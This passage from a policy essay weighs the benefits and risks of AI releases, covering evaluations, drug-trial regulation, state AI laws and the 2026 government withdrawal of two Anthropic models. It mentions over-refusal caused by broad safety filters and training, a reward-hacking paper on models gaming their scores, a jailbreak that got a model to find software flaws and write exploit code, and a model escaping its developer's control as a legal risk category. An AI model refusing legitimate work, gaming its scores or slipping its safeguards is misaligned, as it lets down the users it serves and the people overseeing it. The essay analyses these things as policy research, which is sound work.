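The formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 documents that had lost their comparisons and rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly one in 55 of all its documents was catastrophic. The saving on a task worth $361 was about $55. If reviewers missed one catastrophic document in ten, the saving would disappear once such a mistake cost more than about $30,000 on average, which it easily could in law or medicine.

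All of this is calculated from separate measurements of models and people. Nobody in the GDPval study did the tasks with a model's help, so it can't show how much faster or better people would have worked with one. GDPval is an unusually realistic capability evaluation, but its tasks come with all the information needed to do them. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was missing. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or using a firm's own software.

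Patwardhan and colleagues have a good reason for measuring capability anyway. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, so anyone who waits for productivity statistics will learn about AI's effects late. The statistics do seem to lag. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that AI's effect on overall US productivity growth appears small so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June. High GDPval scores are compatible with small economic gains, but a reader who saw only the scores would expect much larger gains than have occurred so far.

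### A departing economist's complaint

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's team, left in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported on his farewell message to colleagues. According to eWeek's summary, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham wrote that the team was caught between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. He had become frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. WIRED's sources said that at least one other team member had also left, and that OpenAI had grown reluctant to release work on the economic damage AI might do.

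OpenAI told WIRED that its economists do rigorous research on disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued in a message to staff obtained by WIRED that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world has to work on solutions as well as point out problems.

METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham* confirms that Cunningham worked on OpenAI's economic research and now works at METR. The farewell message is known only through WIRED's sources. The claim that OpenAI held back unfavourable findings remains an allegation, and nobody appears to have produced a study that the company suppressed. The absence of such a study is only weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, because outsiders would rarely learn of a study that a company had decided not to publish.

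Kwon's argument doesn't really answer the complaint, because a company can work on solutions and still publish everything its economists find. If it reports a problem only once it has a solution, readers will get a more favorable picture than the economists have.

Cunningham has since worked on how people overestimate AI's effect on productivity, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*. This work suggests what he might have wanted to write about, but it is not evidence that OpenAI stopped him.

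OpenAI has published research on job losses since the dispute. *The AI jobs transition framework*, from April 2026, warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". Its main finding, as Morningstar reported it, was that "just 18%" of US jobs are at relatively higher risk in the near term, and that these are more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to be lost outright. The US has about 160 million jobs, so 18% is nearly 29 million, a number a union could have put in an alarming headline. The report shows that OpenAI is willing to publish on the subject, but because its message is reassuring, it can't show whether the company would publish a frightening result.

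In October, OpenAI took a more useful step by releasing data on how consumers use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can download the data and match them with other economic statistics (*ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026), so they no longer have to rely entirely on OpenAI's interpretation. But OpenAI still decides what to release, and the data don't measure whether people are better off for using ChatGPT.

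### How sponsorship affects drug studies

Medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor's interest matters by comparing company-funded studies with studies funded by others. The most thorough comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that collects and assesses medical evidence. It combined the results of 75 papers on drugs and medical devices.

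*More reasons to question drug-funded research*, in The Medical Republic, reports on a review in which industry-funded studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results and 50 had favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64 and 67. The review found no clear difference in the reporting of harms, but it had too little data on harms to rule out a large one.

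Some of the 27% may reflect better drugs rather than bias, because companies tend to pay for large trials only when a drug has done well in small ones. Drug quality doesn't easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results about 17% less often than those of other studies, though this figure comes from only six papers.

The bias also persisted despite the usual checks on a trial's soundness, such as random assignment and keeping patients from knowing which treatment they got. A sponsor can pass these checks and still influence the result. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the stages where this can happen: framing the question, designing and conducting the study, analysing the data, choosing what to report and wording the conclusions. For example, a company can compare its drug with too low a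 dose of a competitor's. Every measurement may be accurate, but the result will still mislead a patient choosing between the two drugs.

An outside evaluator therefore solves only part of the problem. The testing firm Google hired protected the scores in Sierra Leone, but Google still chose which figure to put on its product page.

### What the FDA requires

Since 1962, companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works, with evidence from well-controlled studies, before selling it in the United States. The company designs and pays for the trials, but the FDA judges the results. Its reviewers set out their judgement in a standard table, the benefit-risk framework. For each of its four rows, they write down the evidence, what remains uncertain, and their conclusion with reasons. The right-hand column below shows what a reviewer might ask in each row about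 a chatbot that advises patients.

| Row | For a drug | For a health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How serious is the illness, and whom does it affect? | How often do people misjudge whether they need care? |
| Current treatment options | What do patients take now, and how well does it work? | How well do search engines and nurse phone lines advise them? |
| Benefit | How much did patients in the trials improve? | Do users recover sooner or avoid needless visits? |
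| Risk and risk management | What are the side effects, and can warnings or monitoring reduce them? | How many emergencies does it miss, and can the product catch them? |

The FDA weighs benefits and risks by judgement, not by formula. How much risk it will accept depends on the first two rows, which cover the severity of the condition and the treatments already available. A drug that damages the nerves may be acceptable for a cancer with no other treatment, but not for hay fever, which already has safe treatments. The second row is in effect the counterfactual, because it shows what patients could use without the new drug. Anthropic's single sentence on whether benefits justify risks includes no equivalent comparison.

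The FDA also has access to far more than the published paper. Before a large trial begins, companies normally agree with the agency on the main outcome it will measure. They later hand over data on each patient so FDA statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors can also visit hospitals to compare the data with medical records.

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers had left 22 unpublished and written up 11 as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files (38 of 74).

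### What trial registration changed

Public registers were meant to give doctors and patients the full record of trials that the FDA already had. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required registration of most drug and device trials after the earliest stage, and required companies to post the results, usually within a year of collecting the main data.

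Registration lets outsiders see when a trial's results go unreported. It also commits researchers to one main outcome in advance. For a useless drug tested on 20 unrelated outcomes, choosing one main outcome in advance cuts the chance of a false success from 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) to 5%.

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US government that were published before and after 2000. Of the 30 earlier trials, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, published after registration had become standard, 2 (8%) did.

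Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved, which made it harder for new treatments to do better. Still, such a large drop suggests that many of the earlier successes depended on researchers' freedom to choose their outcome late. These trials were publicly funded, so the temptation seems not to be limited to companies. An academic who wants to publish, or a safety group that wants to prove AI overrated, could use the same freedom.

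The rules work only if someone enforces them. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers had posted results by the legal deadline for only 41% of the trials that were due, and that 36% still had no posted results. Sponsors can also use contracts to limit what scientists may say, and Devji and Busse note that agreements restricting academic authors' independence are common. An economist who works directly for an AI company is likely to have less freedom than an outside academic, unless the company has promised in writing to publish the study regardless of the results.

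### A product with thousands of uses

The FDA approves a drug for a named use at a stated dose, and a tablet sold ten years later should have the same active ingredient as the tablets in the trial. A general AI model isn't limited to named uses, and its maker can keep changing it. In its October data, OpenAI divides the use of ChatGPT at work into 165 activities, which don't include health questions or homework. A trial with 300 people for each activity would need 49,500 people. The trial would have to start again whenever the company changed the model, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

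Drug regulation offers a partial answer to the problem of a product with too many uses to test. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA hasn't approved it for, but the manufacturer generally may not promote it for them. A similar rule for AI would let a company sell a general chatbot without a trial for every use, but require a trial before the company could advertise that the chatbot improves pupils' maths or patients' health. The company would then have to test a handful of claims instead of thousands of uses. But the uses that most need study may be ones the company doesn't advertise, and the rule wouldn't require trials of those.

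Frequent updates are a harder problem. Clinicians in both Kenyan trials used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released many better models. When the FDA approves a medical device that contains AI, it can also approve a plan for future changes, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each one. That works when the device does one job and the manufacturer can test the new version against the same standard. An update to a general model may improve one use and harm another, as Astra's higher overall score and lower GDPval-AA rating suggest.

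Some of a trial's findings will still apply after the model is replaced, however. People who leave out important symptoms when they describe an illness will probably do the same with the next chatbot. A lab could repeat large trials every year or two to see how people use its products, and rely on quicker tests in between.

Sharing raw data is also harder for AI companies than for drug companies. A drug company can remove patients' names from a table of blood pressures and still give the FDA what it needs, but a chatbot conversation may identify someone through details in every paragraph. Outside researchers could analyse chats on the company's computers and take away only the totals, but they would depend on the company for access.

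Of the safeguards used in drug trials, registration would be the easiest to apply to OpenAI's research, because it doesn't require a product to have a single use or a fixed formula. The company's economists could post each study's question, data and planned method in a public register before they begin. They often work with records the company already holds, so they may have seen some of the results before registering a plan, which would make registration a weaker safeguard than it is in a drug trial. But even a bare list of projects would let outsiders count how many never led to a publication and ask what they were about. The list would also give them some evidence for judging Cunningham's complaint and OpenAI's denial.

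## What laws and official decisions count

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the reporting rules in all three concern danger. They don't require a company to list its studies in a public register or to show that its models benefit the people who use them. By contrast, when US federal agencies use AI in important decisions about people, they have to state the benefit they expect as well as the risks.

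Governments can also take a model away. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for about two and a half weeks because of a security risk. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what their users lost as a result.

### Three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) opens with findings that AI could bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and that regulation "should balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks", but the duties it places on developers cover only the risks.

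SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of that risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of one of these kinds:

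- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The required item closest to a benefit is a statement of the model's "intended uses". A developer could write that its model is for medical research and software without having to say whether it helps with either.

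The law does contain one counterfactual test, which applies to risk. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot, which rules out part of the marginal-risk argument.

New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The main differences are in how quickly developers must report safety incidents and who checks their work:

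| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly audit by an outside firm | No | No | From 2028 |
| First annual state report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Evidence of benefit in developers' reports | Not required | Not required | Not required |

When legislators next revise these laws, they will have a running count of incidents from the annual reports, but no comparable figures on how the same models helped patients or pupils.

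The audit is Illinois's main addition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor also sees the documents unredacted. Similar rules would suit a study of benefits, since they address several ways a sponsor can influence a result. But the auditor's task is to check whether the developer followed the rules on risk. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, took the benefits for granted as a reason to want AI. Illinois Senate Democrats reported that she spoke of AI's "extraordinary promises from curing disease to transforming scientific research" and then turned to the catastrophic risks.

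Developers are still free to publish evidence of benefit. All three states let them put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, and add whatever they like to it. A large developer could also promise in its framework to measure benefits before relying on them, and New York might be able to enforce that promise. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so a court could decide that the promise falls outside it.

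New York and California also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These provisions don't cover claims about benefits, so if a company exaggerates how much its AI tutor teaches, only ordinary advertising laws apply.

### The European Union's code

The EU's rules go further than disclosure, because developers that follow them must decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test models for foreseeable harms.

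One of the chapter's stated aims is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", which implies that wider use would be good. In Commitment 4, reproduced on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers agree to set criteria for acceptable "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, and to decide whether to go ahead based on whether the risks are acceptable. The commitment does not mention benefits. Applied literally, it leads to the same decision for a model that might help cure a disease and one that only writes better advertisements, if the two are equally dangerous.

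Regulators can reasonably require safeguards however useful a model is, just as building inspectors require a fire escape even in a hospital. But the inspectors' standard is already based on a judgement that buildings are useful enough to justify some risk of fire. Nobody would accept any risk from a building with no use. Likewise, whoever decides how much risk from an AI model is acceptable is making an assumption about what the model is worth, whether or not they write it down.

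### Federal agencies' own use of AI

Governments ask for more when they are the customer. In the US, the rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), defines "high-impact" AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which agencies had to follow that December, still uses that definition. The law firm Hunton summarises it as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system that helps decide who qualifies for welfare payments would be an example.

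An agency must test such a system for "both potential risks and benefits" before using it, according to Hunton's summary. It must also write an impact assessment, which *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains has to state the system's purpose, expected benefit, possible risks and data quality. An independent reviewer within the agency then checks the assessment. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum had the same requirements. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum but kept the requirement to consider benefits, so it doesn't seem to depend on which party is in power.

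An expected benefit is only a forecast. If waiting times fall after an agency adopts a model, the reason may be that fewer people applied, so the agency needs some offices without the model for comparison. Ho and colleagues want agencies to use randomised trials and pilots, alongside routine monitoring. They cite a 2025 survey in which 41% of federal agencies were running small AI pilots and only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. A comparison is easiest to arrange during a pilot, because most of an agency's offices don't have the tool yet.

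Agencies also have to protect their right to test what they buy. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence banning any "test or review" of the product. The school got the ban removed in last-minute negotiations. A federal agency could not have accepted such a ban for a high-stakes system without breaking procurement rules. Other customers have no such protection, so a vendor that puts this clause in its standard contract can prevent them from evaluating both the harms and the benefits of its product.

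There is a good reason to require more of agencies than of AI developers. Agencies spend public money, and people who apply for welfare can't take their case to another government. A company's customers can stop paying for a model that doesn't help them, but bystanders can't opt out of an epidemic that somebody started with the model's help. On this view, the law should leave useless products to the market and concentrate on dangers to people who never bought them. The argument assumes that customers can tell whether a product helps, which the software developers in METR's first trial could not. It also assumes that customers have a choice, which they lose when a government orders a model off the market.

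### What the official institutes study

The public bodies that specialise in advanced AI mostly study its dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, a research review written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses, and how to manage them. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, assesses the risks of new models.

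Officials usually study benefits as part of a broader job. The Federal Reserve economists who found only a small effect on productivity so far were studying the whole economy, and an agency that follows M-25-21 looks only at its own systems. Neither could tell a minister within a few days what the public would lose if a particular model disappeared, but CAISI or its British counterpart might already have tested how dangerous that model was.

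### How Anthropic's models came to be withdrawn

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners who defend software against attack. These models preceded the 5.1 versions.

Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the US from using either model without a licence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that export controls suit physical goods, which inspectors can track by serial number. Because the Commerce Department applied these controls to an online service, Americans lost access too.

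The administration said it was protecting national security. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

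Anthropic replied that the technique added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the marginal risk from the technique was close to zero. The government could answer that a small gap in the safeguards might be a sign of larger ones, and that the safeguards were restricting a model better at attacking software than nearly any human. But the Amazon report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it gave no obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from partners whose version already had fewer safeguards.

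Outsiders could not check the government's assessment of the danger. The legal site Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Harvard Law Review found it odd that the Commerce Department had cited a rule on military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, to restrict foreigners of every nationality. The department's letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

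In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said assessment was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). The order had not gone through an interdepartmental review, and Kessler said it didn't need to. Such a review might not have considered the benefits either, because the other departments that review export licences are State, Defense and Energy, and none of them is responsible for hospitals or schools.

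### What people said about the cost to users

The order quickly drew complaints. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in both the cybersecurity and technology industries. More than 125 security leaders, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, signed an open letter arguing that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Fortune, 2026). Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

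Two members of Congress from each party also wrote to the Commerce Department. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), lists fields that use advanced AI, including healthcare and scientific research, and contains 12 questions. The questions cover the legal basis, the evidence of danger, whether other models had the same capability, and how the department would decide to restore access. None of them is about what users were losing because of the order, or whether anyone had tried to estimate this.

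Anthropic didn't supply a figure either, though it had more data than anyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that number probably describes how many people could have used Fable 5. The model had been out for three days, and the statement doesn't report how many people had tried it or what it had done for them.

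A rough estimate of the lost working time would have been possible:

hours lost = (daily users) × (working days) × (extra hours the model saves each user per day)

The extra hours are the time Fable 5 would have saved people compared with whatever they used instead, which for many would have been Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8. If a million people would have used Fable 5 on each of the 12 weekdays between the order and the end of June, and each would have saved ten minutes a day more than with Opus 4.8, they lost 2 million hours. If Fable 5 was no better than Opus 4.8 for their work, they lost only the time it took to switch. Anthropic knew the number of users, and it could have estimated the minutes saved by giving Fable 5 to a random half of a group of volunteers before the launch.

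For people who defend software, the loss depends on how many flaws they would have fixed in those weeks and how many of these an attacker found first, so time saved would be the wrong measure. This loss is harder to estimate than time saved, but the security leaders based their case on it.

### The cost of the new safeguards

The government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

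By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8 instead. In its announcement, Anthropic warned of this loss to users, which would continue after the models returned, but it gave a figure only for the gain in safety.

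Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. They hope that it will help governments decide when to act. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
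- how easily someone could find it

The Amazon technique would probably have scored very low on the first of these, so the scale might have prevented the order. But the scale measures only danger. If a jailbreak scored in the middle, an official would still have to decide whether to leave the model online, which depends partly on who is using the model and for what.

### Do benefits reach officials anyway?

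These laws and the June order can be read as leaving benefits uncounted. California's legislators wrote that regulation should balance benefits against risks, but asked developers to report only on risks. Kessler described an evaluation of risks and did not mention any evaluation of what users would lose. Officials who see a number for the risks but none for the benefits may treat the benefits as zero and therefore restrict too much.

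The other reading is that officials hear about benefits in so many ways that they don't need a report. Customers and investors make a product's popularity obvious. Bove notes that Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Within four days of the order, some of the best-known people in computer security had protested in public. Such concerns also influenced the California law, since legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. By contrast, nobody makes money from warning about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, so the law has to require companies to look for it.

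The way the order ended gives this second view some support. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were the first to get a model back, several days before the general public. Defenders had complained the loudest, and officials may have listened. They may also have acted for the simpler reason that a short list of American organisations is easier to trust than the whole world.

But the evidence of benefits that reaches officials is a poor measure of their size. A company's valuation reflects the profit investors expect. It leaves out most of what users gain beyond the price they pay, and it includes revenue from customers who wrongly think a tool saves them time. National growth figures arrive months later and could never isolate the effect of one model being unavailable for 12 working days.

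Protest also favours people who are organised and close to power. Security executives could get a letter into the national press by Tuesday. A clinic in Nairobi that relied on the same model would have had little chance of being heard in Washington, even though the order was directed at foreigners like its staff. Companies with a lot to lose can also exaggerate the benefits. So a lack of measurement might lead governments to leave a dangerous model on sale because its maker is popular and rich, as easily as it might push them towards caution.

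Officials can also hear warnings of danger informally. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, and insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". The Commerce Department could at least cite its own institute's tests of the models' risks in reply. If a committee member had asked Kessler what American hospitals lost because of the order, he would have had no institute to refer them to.

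## How a missing benefit estimate changes a release decision

Whether a wrong assumption about a model's benefits changes a release decision depends on how large the danger is.

### The arithmetic of one safeguard

Suppose that a lab is considering a filter that blocks some of the questions people ask its model. The filter would cut expected harm by 10 units, where expected harm is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. It would also block useful work worth somewhere between 2 and 40 units. The lab should add the filter if

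harm prevented > value of the work blocked.

If the lab hasn't measured the blocked work and counts it as zero, the filter passes, as would any filter that prevents any harm. If a study puts the value of the blocked work at 25 units, the filter fails, because that is 15 units more than the harm it prevents. If the filter instead prevents 1,000 units of harm, it passes whether the blocked work is worth 2 units or 40, so the study can't affect the decision.

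Measuring the benefit therefore helps only when the harm prevented lies within the plausible range of the benefit. Suppose a filter would prevent 10 units of harm, and the work it would block is equally likely to be worth any amount from 2 to 40 units. The lab's best guess for the value of that work is 21, so without a study it should leave the filter out. A study would change that decision only if the true value were below 10, which has a probability of 8/38, or about 21%. In those cases the blocked work would be worth 6 units on average, so adding the filter would gain 10 − 6 = 4 units. The expected gain from the study is 0.21 × 4, or about 0.8 units. Economists call this gain the *value of information*.

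| Harm the filter prevents | Best decision on a guess of 21 | Value of a study that gives the exact benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave it out | 0 |
| 10 | Leave it out | 0.8 |
| 21 | Either | 4.8 |
| 30 | Add it | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | Add it | 0 |

Counting the benefit as zero is a much worse mistake than skipping the study. In the second row, a lab that counts the benefit as zero adds the filter and loses 21 − 10 = 11 units on average. A rough guess avoids that loss and takes almost no effort, while a perfect study would add less than one unit more. So the case for writing down a plausible range is stronger than the case for running a large trial of every use.

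The harm is usually uncertain too. The high end of Anthropic's August estimate for new biological weapons was 400 times the low end. If the harm a filter prevents could range just as widely, from 2.5 to 1,000 units, a one-in-ten chance of the highest figure adds 100 units to the average, more than the work it blocks could be worth. The lab should add the filter, and it should probably study the harm next, since the benefit would affect the decision only if the harm estimate were much lower.

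### Assumed benefits that excuse a risk

A missing estimate can also make a decision too lax. Suppose testers find the filter would prevent 30 units of harm, but the company asserts that the work it would block is worth 40 and leaves the filter out. If that work is really worth 5, leaving the filter out does 25 units more harm than good. An assumed benefit may not exist at all. For example, developers in METR's first trial thought they were saving time when they were not.

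*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that argues for regulation, quotes the law professor John McGinnis making this type of argument. He sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks", partly because regulation would obstruct progress that brings "extraordinary benefits". But the relevant figure is the benefit a particular rule would prevent, which may be a tiny part of AI's total benefit.

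*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that rules stopping companies from deploying certain models need careful cost-benefit analysis, whereas a rule making developers register large systems with the government has little downside. Registration blocks almost no useful work, so it can pass the test above even if it prevents only a little harm.

### Where to draw the edge of a filter

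Anthropic made a decision like this when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

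If the danger was as great as the tests suggested, a broad filter was better than none, whatever the blocked work was worth. It was probably also better than a delay, because people in other fields got the model sooner and biologists could still use the older one. But the filter covered several kinds of question, and they don't all carry the same risk. Anthropic itself distinguishes between clearly harmful questions, dual-use ones, and a "safety margin" of questions that are very likely harmless. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

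| Questions blocked | Harm prevented | Value of the work blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 900 | 0 |
| Dual-use | 90 | 2–40 |
| Very likely harmless | 10 | 2–40 |
| Whole filter | 1,000 | 4–80 |

The filter as a whole is easily justified, but blocking the least dangerous questions it covers may not be. Even when a model could contribute to a catastrophe, a lab needs some idea of the benefits to decide how many questions beyond the dangerous ones its filter should block.

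On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a more precise filter that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 about most symptoms and lab results, but the filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that such research can be valuable. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, for example, a drug for high blood pressure. The company is therefore setting up separate access for professional researchers.

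The 85% figure is based on the number of requests, and Anthropic does not estimate what the blocked work was worth. Such an estimate might have affected staffing as well as how broad the filter was. If the first version was greatly hindering biologists' work, Anthropic had reason to put more people on the replacement.

### Reasons to study harms more closely

An epidemic can't be undone, which is a good reason to begin cautiously and to spend more on studying the worst harms than on studying benefits. But that doesn't determine how long the caution should last.

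Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model has a flaw that would do 200 units of permanent damage, and that two more months of testing would find it. Waiting prevents 20 units of expected harm. If the model would do 5 units of good a month, waiting is worthwhile because it loses only 10 units of good, but at 15 units a month it loses 30 and isn't worthwhile. If the possible damage were 20,000 units, the lab should wait in both cases. Delay can also do permanent damage, for example when a patient dies before a new drug arrives.

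Another argument is that labs can leave benefits to the market, since customers can stop paying for a useless product but outsiders can't avoid the harm. This assumes that customers can judge their own gains, and it overlooks people who benefit without paying. When one company uses a model to find and fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs the software is safer. A subscription also has a single price for all uses, so its sales can't show how much the biology questions were worth, which a lab needs to know when it sets the filter.

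The objection that benefit claims will become excuses is harder to answer. A company that profits from a release has a motive to find a benefit large enough to justify it, and a precise figure may make the excuse more persuasive. Google's product page shows how this can happen even after a good trial. But companies already make benefit claims without figures, and those are harder to refute. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, for example, contains no number for critics to dispute. A lab could also set a level of risk that no benefit can justify, and consider benefits only when the risk is below that level.

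Supporters of measuring risks more than benefits can add that researchers elsewhere may already favour benefits. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Strauss and colleagues as evidence that research on AI's benefits or profitability is growing much faster than research on its risks. A lab that tests mainly for danger may be correcting that imbalance. But the lab can't learn from research on profits what its own filter is blocking.

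### When rewards depend on what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses an economic model to explain how measuring only part of a job can make the rest worse. Its example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

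In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the personal cost of working depends only on the total effort. The employer pays

wage = fixed salary + bonus rate × measured result,

with a separate bonus rate for each result it can measure. A bonus for one task therefore draws effort away from the others.

For example, suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is willing to spend 10 hours a week on preparation, and the value to pupils is the hours she spends on tested skills multiplied by the hours she spends on creative thinking. She has no reason to prefer either, so she splits the time evenly, as the school asks, and produces a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, she earns most by spending every hour on tested skills, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. The school would do better to pay no bonus, even if the test measured those skills perfectly.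 Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that, in general, the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for other activities that compete with it for time.

A similar problem could arise inside a lab. If managers judge the safeguards team only by how many dangerous requests get through, the team has a reason to keep widening the filter, because its results don't include the useful work that the filter blocks. The lab as a whole does have a reason to protect that work, since customers pay it to be useful. But it gets no reward from safety tests or customers for benefits that users can't easily see, such as pupils still remembering their maths six months later.

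A poor measure of benefit creates its own distortion, so the model doesn't imply that a lab should reward every benefit it can count. For example, a team praised for reducing refusals could train its AI model to give vague answers instead. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) finds that models lose some usefulness through safety training, that a substantial part of this loss doesn't come from outright refusals, and that the loss varies between languages. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems themselves, which may improve their scores at the expense of qualities the scores don't measure, as OpenAI's tutoring model might.

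Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give another worker the rest, with pay closer to a fixed salary. A lab could similarly have one team stop misuse and another investigate how the safeguards hinder legitimate users.

### The case against cost-benefit analysis

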